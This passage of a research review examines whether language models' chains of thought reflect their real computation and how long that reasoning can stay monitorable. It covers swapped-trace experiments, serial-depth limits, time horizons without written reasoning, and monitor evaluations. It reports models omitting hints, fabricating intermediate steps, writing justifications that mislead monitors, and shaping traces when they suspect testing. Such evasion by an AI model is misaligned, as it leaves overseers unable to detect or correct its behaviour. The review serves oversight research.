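The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did at least as well as the models trained on correct ones. Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the correct-trace models' reasoning more valid. On mazes with loops, it raised their accuracy, but the share of their correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the meaning a reader sees in the steps is not the main reason they help, and they warn against treating traces as evidence of human-like thought.

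They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness, because swapping a small share of the traces lowered accuracy, while swapping all of them did not. This does not explain what the model gains from text about another maze. The extra tokens may give it more positions to compute in, as filler tokens do, and it may search several parts of the maze in parallel.

Swapped traces did not help on school mathematics. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the maze study, trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial word problems. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and the hardest test problems needed 23. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

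| Training traces | All problems up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

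Models with swapped traces did slightly worse than models with no traces. They solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. This is what one would expect if they worked out the answer internally and ran out of capacity as the number of operations grew.

In the 10% version of the scrambled traces, most sentences stay intact and the scrambled block still contains all its names and numbers, so the model may still find the values it needs. Accuracy dropped as more sentences were scrambled.

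Models trained only on correct traces also wrote invalid ones when the problems became harder than in training. At 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace, and at 23 operations the share was 31.6%. About half of those traces contained no arithmetic or naming errors, so a reader would have to compare them with the original problem to find the fault. The check is strict, however. A step fails if it uses a different quantity from the one the problem calls for, even if the two have the same value. (In the program-tracing experiments described earlier, the mismatch between correct answers and correct traces was largest when training data were scarce.)

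Small models trained on puzzles may differ from large ones trained on language. The maze models started with random weights and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, while a large language model has been trained on many calculations in which people use words like "carry" and "therefore" before it is trained to reason. Puduppully and colleagues say that their results do not extend directly to leading models. Valmeekam and colleagues partly answer this objection by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, an ordinary language model, on the maze data, with largely similar results. But training a model on swapped traces teaches it that the trace has nothing to do with the problem. The experiments show that a trace can help without making sense, but not how often ordinary training produces such traces.

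### How models add internally

In a 2025 study published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes short sums internally and found separate circuits for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. For 47 + 38, one circuit would compute that the answer ends in 5, and another would estimate that it is in the eighties. But when the researchers asked the model how it had added two numbers, it described the school method of carrying a 1.

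Other studies have found parallel methods. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that computes several remainders at once. For 6 + 8, it computes the sum's remainders when divided by 2, 5, and 10, which are 0, 4, and 4, and combines remainders like these into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which manipulates the helices for the two numbers to produce the helix for the sum.

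Claude described its method after answering, so the description was an explanation, not a scratchpad. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add. A fluent account of a method is therefore weak evidence that the model used it, but we can't infer from this finding whether a carry written before the answer would have affected the answer.

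The same study found a case in which the answer influenced a step written before it. Given a suggested answer to a calculation, the model worked backwards and made up an intermediate value that would lead to that answer. A reader would see an ordinary calculation followed by its result. The researchers say they chose examples where their method worked and that in many other cases it gave no satisfactory explanation, so we don't know how common this is.

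### Where a written value takes effect

Longer calculations give much clearer evidence that models use what they write. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on multiplication with written steps. Without the steps, the model had trouble with three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones.

Zhu and colleagues then changed single values in the model's traces. When the model multiplies 8,493 by 7, it writes a carry of 2 after the first digit, because 3 × 7 = 21. The next step is 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, so it writes a 5, and the product is 59,451. When they changed the carry to 4, the step became 9 × 7 + 4 = 67, and the model gave 59,471, as the altered carry implies.

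The model did not always use the written value. When one digit of the multiplier was 1, it copied the other number into the result, even after a changed carry had altered one of the digits it had just written. Such shortcuts were the most common reason a change had no effect. The words also mattered much less than the numbers, since the model did about as well when trained on traces without words such as "carry" as it did when trained on the full text.

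Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, looked for the stored state in a small transformer that tracks rearrangements of five objects and writes down each new arrangement. The model still predicted the next arrangement almost perfectly when they corrupted any arrangement except the latest, but accuracy fell to 1.7% when they corrupted the latest. This is expected if the model reads the latest arrangement and applies the next move to it, because a correct move from a wrong arrangement always leads to another wrong one.

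Groups of neurons in the last few layers became active for particular arrangements, and 90% of the neurons in the final layer corresponded to an arrangement. When different sequences of moves led to the same arrangement, the same neurons responded, so the model was tracking the arrangement itself and not just recognising familiar sequences.

This dependence on the text can change with training. When Zhang and colleagues included corrupted arrangements in the training data, the model's accuracy when the latest arrangement was corrupted rose from 1.7% to 89.6%. They found signs of the correct previous arrangement in the model's internal vectors and suggest that the model retrieves it from earlier positions. If so, the trace would show a wrong value while the model continued from the right one.

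### Which traces pass which tests

| Trace | Does the model need it? | Does the answer follow a changed step? | Do the steps mean what they appear to mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication steps in a fine-tuned model | Yes, for longer numbers | Usually, apart from shortcuts | The numbers do, and the words are unnecessary |
| Written arrangements of five objects | Yes, for long sequences | Yes, if the change is in the latest one | Yes |
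| Algebra problems in the 2023 chat model | Often | Often | Not tested directly |
| Easy science questions in the same model | Hardly ever | Rarely | Not tested directly |
| Swapped maze traces | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Reasoning models' traces on questions with hints | Not tested | Yes, for inserted thoughts | In part, but they often omit the hint |

The clearest positive results come from small models on tasks too long for a single forward pass, where training tied each written value to a specific state of the problem. None of these studies applied all three tests to the long prose traces of a leading model. For those traces, the evidence is strongest that changing the text can change the answer, and weakest on whether the text gives the model's real reasons.

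## What a reader can infer as models write less

If a task needs a longer chain of operations than one forward pass allows, a model that solves it must have passed some intermediate results through its text. A reader can infer this without establishing whether the trace gives the model's real reasons, which is hard to do.

### Why some steps have to appear

The formula for serial depth after T written tokens, (T + 1) × L, also gives a minimum length for the trace. If a task needs a chain of R layers, a model with L layers must write at least

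T ≥ R / L − 1

tokens. With R = 10,000 and L = 50, that is 199. The actual trace may be thousands of tokens long, but somewhere in it there is a chain of at least 199 tokens in which each depends on the one before.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to reason in writing. A model often writes out steps it doesn't need. A monitor can still catch misbehaviour in those steps, but the model could lose the habit of writing them. They conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, whatever its habits, and that by default people can understand what it writes there.

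Scott Emmons and colleagues tested the idea in 2025. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Emmons's team chose tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought, and found that the models struggled to do them while hiding the relevant behaviour from a monitor. Dhoot repeated the study with 11 models from six families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, and Dhoot also found that unfaithful traces occurred mostly on easy tasks.

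It can still be wrong to infer that a trace is informative because the task is hard. R is usually unknown, because the task may have a shallow solution. In practice, researchers remove the trace and see whether the model fails, but a failure shows only that this model failed with that prompt.

The step that matters to a reader may also be short. A model might need thousands of tokens to carry out a plan but only a single pass to choose it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that all the reasoning in a trace could look harmless, even on a hard task. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, though they think harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection probably do. However, a model that people trust to approve payments can approve a fraudulent one with a single token.

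The argument also doesn't guarantee plain language, since a model could carry results forward in any tokens, including a private code. Korbak and colleagues expect ordinary language because models learn from human text before they learn to reason, and so tend to use words as people do. Reinforcement learning on final answers weakens that tendency, and they cite earlier experiments in which language models trained this way drifted from legible English.

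Finally, L is a design choice. Looped layers raise it, and feeding hidden vectors back into the model removes the need for tokens altogether.

### Calculating the limit for an architecture

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of computation between points that a person can understand. In an ordinary transformer those points are the tokens. Their method starts at each token, follows the operations that produced it backwards, and stops wherever it reaches another token. In symbols, the depth is

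max<sub>u</sub> min<sub>C</sub> (longest path in C),

where u is any readable point and C is any circuit of reasonable size that computes u from the readable points before it. Without the limit on size, an enormous lookup table would make every model look shallow.

Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so the published depth figures are upper bounds. Upper bounds are enough for the necessity argument, because a model can solve a task that needs more depth than the bound only by writing out some of the steps. They don't show that the model can use all of that depth. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the bound rises from 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model, a 2.6-fold increase for 27 times the parameters.

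Architecture matters far more than size. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the vectors, T is the number of tokens in the text, and K is the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows at most in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers in place of attention | (L + T) × log D |
| Hidden vectors fed back as input | K × L × (log T + log D) |
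| Memory of hidden vectors kept between queries | No limit in terms of L, T and D |
| Text diffusion with readable drafts | The depth of one pass |

The figure for recurrent layers may be too high for some current designs, since a computer can evaluate many of their updates in parallel.

The depth of a model's computation between readable points depends on what counts as readable. A text diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. Its depth is that of one round if people can read the drafts, and the total over all rounds otherwise. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds that one such model keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, but warns that a lot of reinforcement learning on outcomes could change this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a draft can also be readable without setting out an argument in order.

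Sheffield and colleagues propose a stricter rule. Tokens count as readable points if the model first learned to produce them from human-understandable material and developers have not since added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Notes and summaries in text therefore add no depth, even when many agents exchange them, but messages made of hidden vectors do.

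A developer can apply this rule before training, which makes it useful for deciding what to build. However, the rule counts a trace as readable even if ordinary reinforcement learning has garbled it. A low score therefore means that long computations have to pass through tokens, but someone still has to check whether the tokens make sense.

By their count, no open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Looping could raise these figures quickly, since running every layer twice doubles a model's depth, which they equate with years of ordinary scaling. They think GPT-6 Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous best models, despite the company's assurance about GPT-4, because those models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

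### Minutes of work without a trace

Depth in operations does not translate into tasks, so other researchers measure directly what models can do when they may not write anything first. They express the result as a time horizon, the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. If h is the horizon and t is the human time for a task, the fitted curve has the form

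P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>),

where β determines how steeply success falls. With a horizon of 3 minutes and β = 1, for instance, the model would solve 80% of tasks that take a person 45 seconds and 20% of those that take 12 minutes.

Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon without written reasoning of about 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems, and that such horizons were doubling roughly every nine months across models. The horizon is measured in the time humans need for the problems, which a model estimated. In 2026, Ward, Gould and Woodruff extended this work to 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and other areas in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5, with prompts and output formats that left no room for written reasoning.

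GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Across the whole period, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. On software tasks with reasoning allowed, others have measured a doubling time of 182 days, about half as long. The two trends separated after GPT-4, when most of the progress began to come from written reasoning.

The weak point of such studies is the data on how long people take to answer each question. Ward and colleagues had real data for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others and used Claude Opus 4.7's estimates for the rest. The trend was roughly the same when they kept only questions with measured times. They also used a second measure, the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed to solve each question in eight attempts. Without a trace, GPT-5.5 could solve questions that took o3-mini about 1,500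 tokens, and this figure doubled every 437 days.

Some of the questions test recall, which needs knowledge more than reasoning. But reasoning models have little practice at answering immediately, so better prompts might raise their scores. Ward and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on what a model could do without showing its reasoning, and they do not claim that any model hides its reasoning.

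They think three minutes might be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction or to judge whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to work out a long-term plan. If the trend continues, the time would rise to about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

GPT-6 Astra may already have overtaken that forecast. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve only those that would take an estimated 6 minutes.

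Going from 6 to 40 minutes takes about 2.7 doublings, which would take 2.8 years at the pace Ward and colleagues found and about two years at Greenblatt's. The benchmarks differ, and so do the people whose times were used for the human estimates, so the 40 minutes should not be plotted on the same curve as GPT-5.5's 3 minutes. The jump between models within UK AISI's own test is better evidence.

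An independent comparison supports this. Understanding AI cites a test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 20% of the tasks, for example, Astra would solve about 68%.

### Better prediction means less need to write

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how the way models are built and trained affects monitorability. According to Inc. Russia, it covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It tracks two abilities, including reasoning without a chain of thought, which improved with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity after pre-training.

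Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i, then over N tokens the perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of ½ the first time and ⅛ the second has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

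The connection makes sense because pre-training largely trains a model to answer in one pass. People often write a result without showing the working. To predict the digits after "983 × 43 =" in such a text, the model has to compute the product within its layers. As it gets better at this kind of prediction, it also gets better at working without a scratchpad.

This would make the loss of visible reasoning a by-product of the main thing developers try to improve. The blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) draws that conclusion from evidence published by several groups. It argues that better perplexity reliably increases what models can do without writing, and that architecture can add to the effect. If so, a looped model, as Astra reportedly is, could do more without writing than its perplexity alone would suggest.

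It is still unclear how much of Astra's jump comes from loops. Sheffield and colleagues say only that public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. A two- or threefold increase in depth could have a large effect. In the earlier experiments on rearranging five objects, going from 12 to 24 layers multiplied the length of the sequences a model could handle by almost six. But a time horizon is measured in minutes of human work rather than steps, so those experiments don't show that such an increase would raise one from 6 minutes to 40.

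Another weakness of correlations with perplexity is that models that predict better have usually also had more parameters, layers and data, any of which might matter in its own right. Perplexity per token also depends on the vocabulary and the test text, so figures from different companies are hard to compare. Draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their time horizons without a chain of thought.

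The second ability in OpenAI's study is controllability, or how well a model can shape what it writes in its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. OpenAI began measuring it in March 2026 because a model that can change its written reasoning when it detects that it is being monitored could make its safety test results look better than they should. 凤凰网 reports that UK AISI found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words.

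A model can have either ability without concealing its reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, and Inc. Russia reports that models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors in separate tests. OpenAI still expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

### Reading the trace or only the actions

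A monitor can read a model's actions, its written reasoning, or both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared these options in 24 test environments. Some tests changed the prompt and measured whether a monitor could tell from the trace that the change had influenced the model. In others, the monitor had to determine which of a few possible methods the model had used to solve a problem, or whether the model had cheated on a coding task.

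The score, called G-mean², multiplies the share of cases with the relevant property that the monitor flags by the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of the cases with the property and doesn't flag 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and giving a monitor more time to reason helped more when it could read the chain of thought. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably harm monitorability, though much larger ones might. One exception was a set of questions testing whether models tell users what they want to hear, where the chains of thought revealed very little.

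These results come from 2025 models. UK AISI has since tested newer ones, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated when the institute warned of the problem in May.

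In one of the institute's tests, a monitor did worse when it could read the chain of thought. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card for the model doesn't give the number of records or explain the result.

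UK AISI points out that models from the same family may share blind spots. That alone doesn't explain the result, since the same monitor did better without the trace. The monitor would need a blind spot specific to the other model's reasoning, such as a tendency to accept justifications it might have written itself. Testing a monitor from another company could help settle this, but OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models.

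Existing evidence suggests that traces usually help a monitor, but a monitor that trusts them as explanations may do worse than one that never sees them. What a model writes can still be very informative. Exame also reports on an OpenAI study that counted how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers would have had trouble learning this from the models' actions. But a model may have suspected a test even when it didn't write that it did, because forming that suspicion takes very little reasoning.

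### Keeping traces informative

The most direct remedy is to have models write more. In a 2025 study, OpenAI's researchers trained a series of models spanning about a hundredfold range in pre-training computation and let each reason for different lengths of time. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often replace a larger one that reasoned briefly, with slightly lower capability and much better monitorability. They call this tradeoff a monitorability tax. They trained each model only once, and their comparison leaves out the extra waiting time. A company that serves millions of requests has a strong incentive to use the larger model with brief reasoning instead.

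Questioning the model after it finishes a task takes less computation, because the extra computation is needed only in cases that someone wants to examine. The researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. The monitor could infer more when it read the reasoning behind the reply than when it read the reply alone, but the results are preliminary.

Developers could also train for informative traces. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a stage at the end of training that rewards a chain of thought for the information it carries about the model's own output. If C is the trace and Y the output, that information is

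I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model answers yes or no equally often, so that H(Y) is 1 bit. If its trace allows a reader to predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the trace has supplied 0.53. A trace that settles the answer supplies the full bit.

Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, in one case because training had compressed them. Monitorability improved in all three. In models whose traces had not degraded this way, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the final answer depended more on the trace. The method needs no human labels. It also needs no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one.

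However, mutual information does not depend on what words mean to people, so the model from the previous section that writes "carry 0" when there is a carry would earn as much reward as one that writes "carry 1". The monitors' improvement suggests that this did not happen much in these experiments, but longer training could have a different effect. The reward also measures how well the reasoning predicts the output, not whether it includes what caused the output. An argument for option B predicts B perfectly well even if it leaves out the hint that prompted it.

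Leaving the trace out of the reward does not fully protect it either. OpenAI had found that models trained against a monitor of their reasoning can learn to hide bad behaviour from it, and proposed rewarding only the outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can still make traces less informative. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may reason in the same style. Because the output depends on the trace, a safe-looking trace also makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper offers a countermeasure for each effect.

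Companies can also decide not to build or release a model whose reasoning they cannot follow. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer might return to an earlier version if monitorability falls during training, or abandon a new architecture. They do not want an absolute rule, because some kinds of training on the reasoning might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify the lost visibility.

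OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring as one of several layers of protection, along with isolated training environments and limits on what a deployed model may do. The company now tests monitorability during training and before deployment. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that the other layers can replace monitoring. It finds no promising backup for reading the chain of thought and predicts that within a year the method will very probably be unable to do what OpenAI now relies on it to do.
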